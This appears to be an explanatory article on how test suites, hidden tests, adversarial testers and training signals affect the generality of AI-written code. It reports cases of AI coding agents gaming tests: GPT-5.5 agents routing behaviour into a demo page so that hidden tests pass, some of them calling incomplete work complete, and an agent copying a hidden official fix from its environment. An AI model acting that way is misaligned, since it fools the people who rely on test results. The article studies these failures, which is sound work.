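When the agent had less information, fewer fixes passed the generated test, and slightly fewer were correct. The share that overfit did not fall reliably. For Claude, it rose from 64% to 72% when only the test was hidden, but fell to 57% when the details were hidden too. The samples are so small that one or two fixes could reverse these differences.

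Hiding a test stops a model from copying the expected answer, but it doesn't improve the test. If the test covers only one ordinary value, a model can still pass it with narrow code by trial and error. Hiding the test also removes information that a programmer could legitimately use.

Ahmed and colleagues also let the models see the real tests. Among fixes that passed them, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else. The number of bugs that Claude fixed rose only from 229 to 243. Even that count is generous, because no other tests checked the new behaviour, so a fix that memorised the real tests would have counted as correct. Even the best available tests did not help these models much with bugs they couldn't already fix. Both models are old, and newer ones may use the same feedback better.

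### A perfect score without the product

An agent can also leave out part of the product and still pass tests it cannot read. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a table component for websites. The component lets users sort the table, select rows, resize columns and navigate by keyboard. The original was built with the React framework, and the agents had to recreate it for Angular, another framework, as a library that programmers could use on any page.

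A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the behaviour in a web browser. Because a browser cannot display a library by itself, the tests ran on a demonstration page that used it. The researchers varied the agents' access to the tests:

- Some agents had no access.
- Some could run the tests, with a warning to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- Others could run the tests without that warning, and their instructions gave less guidance on how to work.

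Agents with access saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but never its code. The researchers inspected four parts of the component to see whether the demonstration page really used the library. Each cell in the table lists three runs in order.

| Agent's model | Access to tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts that bypassed the library, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
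| Claude Opus 4.7 | With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Agents that ran the tests fixed nearly all of the missing behaviour. But every GPT-5.5 agent that ran them put most of that behaviour directly into the demonstration page. The library contained either an unused second version or no working version. A programmer who installed the library for a different page would have found that sorting or resizing didn't work. The GPT-5.5 agent that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. Like the agents without access, it delivered a library but no demonstration page, so the researchers scored the library afterwards.

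Ma and colleagues confirmed this with what was effectively a mutation test. They replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. They checked 12 unused library parts this way, and none affected the test results.

The higher scores do not show that the code became more general. Agents with access used the same 222 tests during their work that were later used to score it, and the experiment had no second set of behavioural tests. Those tests were held out from agents without access, so comparing 222 with 177 compares a score on visible tests with a score on held-out ones.

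Inspecting the library worked as a held-out check because the instructions required every agent to write reusable components, but the tests did not cover this. A fair additional test could build a second page using only the library. If the agents could also run that test, they would have to put the behaviour in the library to pass it, though they might still neglect something else that no test checked.

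Ma and colleagues consider both gaming and incompetence as explanations. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew what it was leaving out. Others described their incomplete libraries as complete, so they may not have recognised the problem. The experiment used a single task with three runs per condition, so it shows that this can happen with capable agents but not how often.

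### Tests in the prompt

Tests can also help in a simpler way, by supplying details missing from the task description. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five small models 148 hard Python exercises from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt contained none, about half, or all of the tests. The models wrote their programs without running anything, and the researchers then checked the programs against the full test suite.

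| Model | No tests shown | Half shown | All shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 24.3% | 41.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 54.7% |
| OpenCoder | 17.6% | 29.7% | 37.8% |
| Ministral | 15.5% | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 49.2% |

These are the shares of exercises each model solved on its first attempt. Telling the models not to use the tests made little difference. Given all the tests, Phi-4 solved 56.8% of exercises with this instruction, slightly more than without it.

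The last column cannot measure generality, because the models had seen every test used to score them. The middle column is more informative, because a program also had to pass the hidden half of the tests to count as correct. Seeing half of the tests produced about 60% of the improvement from seeing all of them, so the models were not simply passing the visible half at the expense of the rest. But this doesn't prove that they passed more hidden tests than before, because some of their earlier programs may already have passed all the hidden tests and failed only a visible one. Showing that would require separate pass rates for the two halves.

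Some of the improvement came from unclear exercises. One exercise called for a program that reads data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, all five models wrote programs that took an ordinary file path. The tests used addresses beginning with `file://`, and models that saw them wrote programs that passed but accepted only that format for local files. These programs were arguably less general, given the ordinary meaning of the description.

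Seeing more tests sometimes made a program worse. In another exercise, the program had to report an error if a list of countries was missing. OpenCoder solved it when shown half of the tests, but when shown all of them, it copied an empty list from one test as the default, so a missing list no longer caused an error. Across the experiment's 854 individual tests, showing all the tests led each model to pass between 213 and 230 that it had failed before and to fail between 32 and 49 that it had passed.

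Visible tests also changed how the programs were organised. Phi-4 divided one program into four reusable functions when it saw no tests, but wrote a single block of code with at most one helper when it did. Both versions passed, so the difference did not affect the test results. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found this pattern in many of the programs they read, but they chose programs that had changed a lot, so the examples don't show how common it was.

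The researchers did not see models overfit to weak suites, and they attribute this to BigCodeBench's unusually precise tests. The results may not apply to a suite as sparse as the four leap-year cases, or to the much larger models programmers now use.

### Choosing which tests to show

Tests of features that already work are usually the safest to show an agent. They protect against the kind of damage that generated tests reduced in the Java repairs, and the agent has little reason to write special cases for them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives some evidence from newer models. Agents added a series of features to a program, with the tests for each new feature hidden. The success rates of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 rose by four to five points when the models could see the tests for earlier features. Some of that increase came because the old tests revealed names and conventions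 that the new feature also had to use, and those belong in the specification.

Harder tests are worth showing when the agent could write the right code but has misunderstood the task or overlooked a requirement. For example, a test showing that 2200 is not a leap year could help a programmer who knows the 400-year rule but forgot to apply it. If the agent can't write the right code, the test may only lead it to add another special case, or to break something else while trying to pass every test at once. Running tests the agent hasn't seen is the only way to tell these outcomes apart.

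Suppose the programmer of the near miss adds an exception for 2200. The code then passes all seven visible tests, but it has about a 98% chance of failing at least one of three hidden tests on randomly chosen century years.

If the programmer knew the three years in advance, they could pass the tests by adding three more exceptions. A visible test can guide the programmer, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the code follows the general rule.

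A property test can partly serve both to tell a coding agent what the code must do and to check that code on inputs the agent hasn't seen. For example, the agent can read the rule that any 400 consecutive years must contain 97 leap years without learning which starting year the next run will use. The test should not include the reference solution, because the agent could copy it or call it directly.

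#### Keeping held-out tests hidden

An agent can sometimes find hidden tests even when they are kept out of its prompt. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to fix a connection problem in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The agent found the official fix and the hidden tests in its environment, ran the tests, and submitted the official fix as its own. The remedy is to run hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent cannot read.

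Error messages can also reveal answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents improved a program that processed recordings of Quran recitation, and the failure reports in the first experiment included the expected answers. For the second experiment, the researchers removed those answers, set aside 107 of the 258 recordings, and scored the final programs on those 107 without the agents' involvement.

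*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar procedure for improving an AI agent over several rounds. At the start, the system divides the test cases into fixed visible and held-out sets. The agents that make the improvements see only the visible cases. After each round, the system records the overall pass rate on the held-out cases but no details of the failures. The developers use this rate to watch for overfitting and do not try to maximise it. If they kept choosing the version with the best held-out score, those cases would gradually stop being independent evidence.

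In the developers' largest trial, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on visible cases and 10.5 points on held-out ones. They treat the close match as evidence that the improvement was general. There were only 81 visible cases and 19 held-out ones, so the agent passed nine more visible cases and two more held-out ones. Two more passes are encouraging, but one different result would have changed the held-out gain to about 5 or 16 points. In the smaller trials, which had four to eight held-out cases, a single case changed the held-out rate by 12 to 25 points.

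When code fails a held-out test, the programmer needs some information to fix it. If leap-year code fails on 2200, the tester could explain that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, without naming the year that failed. The programmer then knows the requirement but has no specific answer to hard-code, so the tester can use 2200 again. If the programmer needs to see the year, the tester should move the 2200 test to the visible suite and hold out another century year instead.

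## Does choosing among candidate programs with adversarial tests help?

An AI model can write many programs for the same task and use tests to choose which one to submit. In the simplest case, nobody revises the programs, so they can't be patched to pass a particular test.

### What better tests change

Suppose a share p of the candidates is correct, every correct one passes the tests, and each wrong one passes with probability f. Out of N candidates, about Np correct ones and N(1 − p)f wrong ones pass. N cancels, so the share of passing candidates that are correct is

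p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are correct and all 30 pass the tests. If f, the fraction of wrong candidates that pass, is 0.4, then 28 wrong ones also pass, and 30 of the 58 survivors (52%) are correct. If harder tests lower f to 0.1, only seven wrong ones pass, and 30 of the 37 survivors (81%) are correct. Drawing 1,000 candidates with the weaker tests leaves 300 correct ones among 580 survivors, which is still 52%.

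More candidates do make it likelier that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula that combines the two effects. If a system submits a random passing candidate, or nothing when none passes, its chance of submitting a correct program is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the probability that a candidate is correct and passes, and s is the probability that it passes at all. For p = 0.3, this gives:

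| Candidates | f = 0.4 | f = 0.1 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 49% | 51% |
| 5 | 51% | 73% | 83% |
| 20 | 52% | 81% | over 99.9% |

With the weaker tests, there is almost nothing to gain after the fifth candidate.

The formula also covers unfair tests, which correct programs pass only with probability τ. The ceiling a/s then depends on f/τ, so new tests raise the ceiling only if they lower that ratio. Tests that cut f from 0.4 to 0.3 but also reject 30% of correct programs would lower the ceiling from 52% to 50%.

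A filter can't improve the result when there is only one candidate. Iyengar found that a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, but only 25.1% when a language model could reject the fix.

### The limit on resampling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write dozens or hundreds of programs for each HumanEval and MBPP exercise, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked them with the extended suites. Among the programs kept, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, the share of kept programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts filtered by the original tests would let them catch up.

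Extra attempts can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues built a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, in which 87% of programs for easy exercises are correct and 13% of those for hard ones are. Easy exercises make up 58% of the total. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs in both groups. By the formula above, 96% of passing programs are correct on easy exercises, compared with 37% on hard ones. Most easy exercises produce a passing program straight away, so later attempts go mostly to hard exercises, where most passing programs are wrong.

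If a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, one attempt per exercise earns 0.34 points on average, while unlimited attempts earn 0.15, even with no penalty for computing. In the researchers' experiments with real programs from four models, the best number of attempts was five or fewer when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one.

Later work has shown that f depends on which model writes the programs as well as on the tests. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted about 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so its programs that pass are still more likely to be correct. But the mistakes it does make are harder to catch, so test suites may need hardening as models improve.

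### Agreement between programs and tests

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people. For a new task there may be only a few of those, and a model has to write the rest. An early method, CodeT, has the same model write both the programs and the tests, and assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with one another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, describe how it chooses:

1. Run every program on every test.
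2. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
3. Score each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and submit a program from the top group.

Suppose a model writes four correct leap-year programs and three copies of the near miss. It also writes five tests: the known cases for 2000, 1900 and 2023, the correct test "2100 is false", and the incorrect test "2100 is true". Each group passes four tests, so the correct programs win with a score of 16 (4 × 4) to 12 (3 × 4). With five copies of the near miss, they would lose 20 to 16.

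With the old model code-davinci-002, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval exercises solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs alone solved 55.1%, so the expected answers in the tests were useful even though some were wrong. On CodeContests, which has harder problems, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

Chen and colleagues also varied who wrote the tests. When a weaker model, CodeGen, wrote both the programs and the tests, CodeT solved 36.7% of HumanEval. When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests instead, CodeT solved 47.7%. Because CodeGen wrote the programs in both cases, this is fairly direct evidence that better tests lead to better choices.

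The assumption about wrong programs often fails. For 53 of the 164 exercises, another of the models generated a correct program that was not in the top group. The researchers attributed most of these cases to the model misunderstanding the task, which can produce many programs with the same mistake.

### Inputs that tell candidates apart

Most test inputs do not help in choosing between two programs. For example, the near miss and the reference solution give the same output for 2028 but different outputs for 2100.

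S\* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) generates 16 programs, revises them using the public tests (the few that come with the problem), and groups them by their outputs on generated inputs. For each pair of groups, it compares one program from each. A model writes inputs meant to separate the two programs, then picks the better one based on what they return when run. The model doesn't have to predict an output in advance.

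A comparison of selection methods on LiveCodeBench, with eight candidates per problem, gave these averages across four models:

| How the program was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Public tests only | 53.8% |
| Generated tests with expected outputs | 55.3% |
| A model compares the code | 55.7% |
| Inputs made to separate candidates | 57.5% |

The paper reports an average of 53.1% for generated tests and concludes that they didn't help, but its four results average 55.3%. With the corrected average, separating inputs beat ordinary generated tests by only about two points. S\*'s overall gains are much larger, but they also come from sampling more programs and revising them.

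Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to find inputs on which two programs give different outputs. The reward was 1 for a legal input that separated the programs, 0 if their outputs matched, and −1 for an illegal input. To choose among 64 programs, their system ran them all on 512 inputs and favoured those that most often gave the most common output. With programs from one Qwen3 model, the system solved more problems on all five benchmarks than the same vote on random inputs, by 0.8 to 6.3 points. Each method used the same number of inputs, but an agent that analyses two programs before writing an input uses more compute than a random generator.

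Choosing among candidate programs can also take little compute. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, Ouyang and Chen (2026) find inputs with a fuzzer, a tool that automatically varies inputs to reach new parts of the code, and then group programs by behaviour without further calls to a language model.

### How AdverMCTS works

The methods above mostly finish writing programs before they start choosing among them. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between writing and choosing, so tests found early also affect which programs the model writes later. It runs two searches side by side, one for programs (the solver) and one for tests (the attacker), using the same language model for both.

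Each search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It keeps a tree of partial plans, extends a promising branch, tries out the result, and updates the estimated value of every step that led there. The steps in the solver's tree are pieces of reasoning about the problem, while those in the attacker's tree are ideas for tests, such as trying very large prime numbers.

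1. The solver adds a reasoning step and writes a complete program from it.
2. The program enters a shared pool if it passes all the public tests and every test the attacker has contributed so far.
3. Once the pool holds at least two programs, the attacker reads them and writes several inputs. The system runs the pool on each and keeps the input that produces the most disagreement, which also determines the attacker's reward.
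4. An arbiter, which is again the same model, reads the problem, the input and the competing outputs. It decides which output is right or discards the input as invalid.
5. The input and the chosen output become a permanent test. The solver's search lowers the value of the reasoning behind any program that fails it.
6. At the end, the system ranks all the programs by the share of public tests they pass, and breaks ties by the share of the attacker's tests they pass.

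If a pool contains the near miss, the reference solution, and a program that treats 2000 as the only century leap year, the attacker gains nothing from the input 2028 because all three return true. The input 2100 exposes the near miss, and 2400 exposes the third program. After that, no new program with either mistake can enter the pool.

### Results on APPS and TACO

Li and colleagues tested the system on 300 problems each from APPS and TACO, two collections of competition-style exercises. They gave the searches at most five public tests per problem and used hidden tests to score the final program. Every search method had 16 rollouts, each of which extends the search once and tries the result. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with two small Qwen3 models, averaged over three difficulty levels.

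| Method | APPS, 4B | TACO, 4B | APPS, 8B | TACO, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 25.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Best of 16 on the public tests | 36.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 |
| PG-TD (searches word by word) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 24.3 | 23.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts (plans, then code) | 40.7 | 33.3 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| LATS (searches whole programs) | 38.7 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| MCTS-Thought (searches reasoning steps) | 43.3 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 21.7 |
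| RethinkMCTS (also repairs bad steps) | 44.0 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 25.3 |
| AdverMCTS | 49.7 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 |

AdverMCTS came first in all four columns, beating the best competitor by 17, 9, 13 and 8 problems out of 300. The smaller leads could partly be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for leads in all four. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 73.3% of the APPS problems, compared with 36.0% for a single program.

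The attacker and the arbiter make additional model calls, so AdverMCTS uses more compute per rollout than a search without them. Li and colleagues therefore also counted tokens. AdverMCTS with 16 rollouts solved more problems and used fewer tokens than a search without an attacker with 32 rollouts. They made this comparison with only one baseline, so AdverMCTS's leads over the others might shrink if all methods used the same number of tokens.

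#### How many wrong programs got through

In slides for the 2026 ICML conference, Li and colleagues state that 56.7% of solutions that passed the public tests still had bugs. In the paper, 56.7% is the share of those buggy solutions that the attacker's tests caught (165 of 291). The paper's other percentages imply that about 564 programs passed the public tests, so roughly 52% of them were wrong, slightly less than the share given in the slides.

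| Programs that passed the public tests | Number | Rejected by the attacker's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 291 | 165 (56.7%) |
| Correct | about 273 | about 44 (16.1%) |

The attacker's tests therefore had a false-acceptance rate of 43.3%. Using them as a strict filter would raise the share of correct programs among the remaining candidates from 48% to 65%, even though they reject one correct program in six.

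#### What the attacker contributed

Li and colleagues changed parts of the system one at a time, using the 4B model.

| Version | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| Attacker can't see the pool's code | 46.0% | 34.7% |
| Attacker samples test ideas without a tree search | 45.7% | 34.0% |
| Attacker explores its tree at random | 43.7% | 32.3% |
| Majority vote replaces the arbiter | 43.7% | 32.7% |
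| No attacker (MCTS-Thought) | 43.3% | 31.0% |

An attacker that searched at random, or one whose tests took their expected outputs from a vote, was barely better than no attacker. Adding a second agent therefore helps little unless it finds the right inputs and they are labeled with the correct outputs.

Using the tests to rank the finished programs also mattered. When the tests only lowered the scores of programs that failed them, the system solved 46.0% of APPS. Increasing the attacker's rollouts from one to two per round raised the result on the hardest APPS problems from 31% to 36%, but further increases did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. Li and colleagues suspect that a longer search for disagreement finds more borderline inputs, which make poor tests.

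### When every candidate shares the mistake

The attacker earns a reward only if programs in the pool disagree. If they all wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year, that input earns no more reward than 2028. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that disagreement is still the right target for choosing among programs. They are right that it suits this purpose, since no choice can avoid a bug that every program shares. But in that case the system will submit a wrong program with no sign of the error.

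Nobody measured how often all the programs in AdverMCTS agree on a wrong answer, but the voting experiment gives a hint. On TACO, using the pool's most common output as the expected answer produced a valid test only 37.9% of the time. If wrong answers outnumber right ones this often on inputs where the programs disagree, the programs probably all give the same wrong answer on some other inputs.

Adding programs from a second model helps less than expected because different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that mixing two models on mathematics problems would gain five percentage points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

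A property test, such as checking that 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years, could still reject the whole pool because it doesn't depend on disagreement among the candidates.

### When the arbiter is wrong

The arbiter's labels were valid 79.9% of the time on TACO, about twice as often as the majority vote's. About one test in five still had a wrong answer or an invalid input.

Suppose the arbiter mistakenly produces the test "2100 is true", which the near miss passes and the reference solution fails. Both programs pass the public tests, so if this is the only test the attacker has added, the system submits the near miss. The wrong test also keeps later programs that follow the correct rule out of the pool, so the attacker is left comparing wrong programs with one another, and the solver learns to avoid the reasoning that produced the correct program.

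The final ranking slightly limits the damage from bad tests because it uses the share of tests passed instead of requiring a perfect score. A correct program that fails one bad test can still win if its rivals each fail two good ones. The rule for entering the pool does not allow for bad tests in this way.

Asking several models to judge helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges, and taking the majority vote of nine calls instead of relying on one made almost no difference. On science questions, the same change gained 1.2 to 4.8 points.

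### When no candidate is correct

If p is zero, every program that passes is wrong, however good the tests are, and drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one will pass. With f at 0.1, a single wrong candidate has a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88%, assuming that they pass or fail independently.

A strict filter can reject every candidate and report failure. CodeT, S\* and AdverMCTS instead rank their candidates, so they normally submit the top one even when all of them are wrong. A developer who would rather have no program than a wrong one would need to add a rule for when to submit nothing.

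This situation is common on hard problems. Li and colleagues ran the search without an attacker but gave it all the hidden tests, both to guide it and to choose the final program. Even then, it solved only 55.3% of APPS problems and 43.7% of TACO problems. AdverMCTS achieved about half of the improvement that the hidden tests provided, without seeing them.

Generating more candidates may not produce a correct program either. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B answered mathematics problems correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. For tasks like those, someone has to revise the code or change the model that writes it. Code-A1 attempts the latter by training a code-writing model against an attacker model.

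## Does training against an adversarial tester produce more general code?

Unlike choosing among candidates, training changes the model that writes the code, so what the model learns from one task's tests can affect the code it later writes for tasks that have no tests.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a task, software runs them on tests, and each program earns a reward, such as 1 for passing every test and 0 for failing any. The training software then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write programs like those with above-average rewards and less likely to write programs like the rest. A common version, GRPO, measures how far each program's reward R lies from the group's mean μ, in units of the group's standard deviation σ:

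advantage = (R − μ) / σ

Suppose a model writes eight leap-year programs. Three are correct, three are copies of the near miss, and two always return false.

| Program | Advantage with the four known cases | Advantage with "2200 is false" added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| Near miss | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| Always false | −1.73 | −0.77 |

If the four known cases are the only tests, training reinforces the near miss as strongly as the correct program. Accepting a wrong program during training does more damage than letting through one bad submission, because the model may learn a habit, such as handling only the exception it was given, and repeat it on other problems. Tests can also be too easy or too hard to be useful. If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model gets no training signal.

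In most of the experiments below, the coding model never sees the tests, so it can't hard-code their answers. The greater risk is that it writes code that is almost correct and still passes the tests.

### Hillis's parasites

Training a solver and its tests together is an old idea. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which sort a list by comparing fixed pairs of positions and swapping any pair that is out of order. He wanted to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The software kept the networks that did best on test lists, then combined and mutated them to make the next generation.

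Without evolving tests, the best network used 65 comparisons. Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Small sets of lists became "parasites", which scored well when the networks tested on them failed to sort them. The best network then used 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design. When the networks got better at one set of lists, the parasites shifted to others. This kept the networks from settling on a mediocre design and reduced the time spent testing them on lists that most could already sort. Biologists call this kind of mutual adaptation coevolution.

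Unlike an ordinary program, a sorting network can be checked for full generality with a fixed set of inputs. A network that sorts all 65,536 lists of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen values.

### Better tests that stay fixed

Training against an adaptive tester is worth the extra effort only if it works better than training against a good set of fixed tests. In *HARDTESTS*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied how much the quality of fixed tests matters. They collected 47,136 programming-contest problems and made new tests for about 32,500 of them.

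GPT-4o wrote some small inputs directly, but it mostly wrote programs that generate inputs. Some of these programs produced random inputs, and others produced "hacking" inputs, each aimed at a particular wrong or slow approach. A validator removed illegal inputs, and up to eight human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs.

The researchers measured the tests in two ways:

- **Precision** is the share of accepted programs that are correct. False acceptances lower it.
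- **Recall** is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. False rejections lower it.

Precision was 11.3 percentage points higher on average than with existing collections, and recall was 17.5 points higher. *HardTestGen* (2026), the team's later conference slides, lists gains of 11.2 points in precision and 11.0 in recall.

The improvement depends on who wrote the programs. For programs that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for Codeforces problems, precision was 69.8%, compared with 50.4% for TACO's tests. For human-written programs, it was 79.1%, slightly below TACO's 81.5%. This drawback is limited here because only model-written programs matter for training.

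The contribution of the hacking inputs is less clear. In the paper, adding them raised precision for the 7B model's AtCoder programs from 81.9% to 85.6%. The slides report a rise from 64.7% to 79.2% for the same model in a revised evaluation.

#### Three ways of training on them

He and colleagues then trained models in three ways, using data that excluded LiveCodeBench's problems, and tested them on 105 of those problems. Pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

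| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning from a teacher (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B)** | | |
| Before training | 16.95% | 27.62% |
| All 46,600 of the teacher's solutions | 32.86% | 53.33% |
| The 13,000 solutions that passed the tests | 25.24% | 39.05% |
| **Learning from its own solutions (Qwen3-4B)** | | |
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| About 5,000 solutions that failed | 34.00% | 54.92% |
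| About 5,000 random solutions | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| About 5,000 solutions that passed | 36.00% | 60.00% |
| **Reinforcement learning (Qwen3-4B)** | | |
| Rewards from TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Rewards from HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

When the model learned from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, filtering out failed solutions made the model perform worse. But the filter also removed more than two-thirds of the examples, so the comparison mostly shows that quantity mattered. Training another model on 13,000 unfiltered solutions would have allowed a fairer comparison.

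When a model was trained on its own solutions, the ones that passed worked best, although even they lowered pass@1. Training on random solutions led to a lower pass@1 than training on failed ones, which is hard to explain if only correctness matters.

Reinforcement learning gives the cleanest comparison because only the tests differed. Training with TACO's tests made the model slightly worse at single attempts, while training with the better tests improved it slightly. The gap between the two is about two and a half problems out of 105 with one attempt and eight problems with ten. With only one training run for each set of tests, chance could account for much of the single-attempt gap and some of the ten-attempt gap.

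*EvolveCoder* describes a related dataset, whose developers revised the tests over several rounds to break the programs that had passed so far. The measured pass rate fell from 43.80% to 31.22%, which shows only that the tests got stricter. *EvolveCoder* also reports that reinforcement learning with the harder tests improved Qwen3-4B.

A clear improvement after training would not prove that the tests caused it. Engineer's Codex's *LLMs Can Improve at Code by Training on Their Own Wrong Answers* describes a method that trains a model on its own solutions without checking any of them. Qwen3-30B's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The method also changes how randomly the model picks its words, so it isn't directly comparable with the random solutions in the table. Still, the result is a reason to compare training that uses tests with training that doesn't, as well as with the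 original model.

### How Code-A1 works

Fixed tests can become too easy as the coding model improves. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, replaced them with a second model that learns to write harder ones. Both models start as copies of the same Qwen model, and the tester gets some extra practice in writing tests. For each question, they go through these steps:

1. The coding model writes eight programs.
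2. The testing model reads the question and one of the programs, and writes eight suites of five tests for it. It does this for every program.
3. A reference solution checks each test. If the test crashes the reference or repeats another test, the system discards it. If only the expected answer is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference's answer.
4. Each program runs on the new tests and on stored tests that earlier programs failed.
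5. The system updates both models, using opposite goals.

Let P be the share of new tests that a program passes, H the share of stored tests it passes, and V the share of the tester's tests that were valid as written. The rewards are:

coding reward = (H + P) / 2

testing reward = V/2 + (H − P + 1)/4

The coding model averages P over all the suites for its program, while the tester earns a separate reward for each suite. If the store has no tests for the question, the coding reward is P and the testing reward is V/2 + (1 − P)/2. The formulas give validity and difficulty equal weight. Training became unstable when the researchers rewarded only difficulty, and the tester settled on trivial tests when they rewarded only validity.

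Suppose the program is the near miss and the store contains "2100 is false" and "2028 is true". The near miss passes one of them, so H is 0.5. The table shows the rewards for three valid suites.

| New tests | P | Coding reward | Testing reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary years | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.375 |
| Three ordinary years, two century years it gets wrong | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 1.275 |
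| Five century years it gets wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.125 |

The tester earns the most by breaking the program, and the coding model can respond only by writing programs that are harder to break.

The store, which the researchers call the Mistake Book, discourages the coding model from bringing back old bugs. Each failure adds to a test's count, each pass subtracts from it, and the test leaves the store when its count reaches zero. The attacker loop without training keeps every breaking test in its suite permanently. With the Mistake Book, an old bug could return after its test has left the store and go unnoticed until the tester finds it again.

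The reference solution protects correct programs from tests that expect wrong answers. If the tester writes "2100 is true", the system changes it to "2100 is false" and the tester loses some of its validity reward. But the check has no input validator, so a test with an illegal input, such as year 0, could still penalise a correct program.

One training question shows how the tester improved. The program had to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. One candidate program could report the same three numbers twice if the list had enough repeats. It passed the eight fixed tests and every test the untrained tester wrote, including a list of four zeros. After training, the tester wrote lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

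### When one model does both jobs

The last column of the rewards table shows why the two models have opposite goals and separate parameters. If one model did both jobs and tried to maximise the sum of the rewards, it would do best with the five ordinary years. It would lose a little reward for writing easy tests but gain twice that amount for passing them. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion.

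A common way to stop a model from tailoring easy tests to its own code is to hide the code while it writes the tests, but this also prevents it from targeting particular bugs. A separate tester model can safely read the code because it gains nothing when the program passes.

The argument is plausible, but the experiment did not measure collusion, because the single-model version trained for comparison always hid the code. The sum of the rewards may also exaggerate the problem. GRPO compares test suites with each other, so a suite that breaks the program can still have a higher advantage than an easy one, even when the same model wrote the program. Only an experiment could show how strongly a shared model would drift towards easy tests.

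### Small gains over fixed tests

The researchers tested the trained coding models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which use EvalPlus's extended suites, and on BigCodeBench. These are the average scores across the three benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | Fixed tests | One model, code hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
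| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

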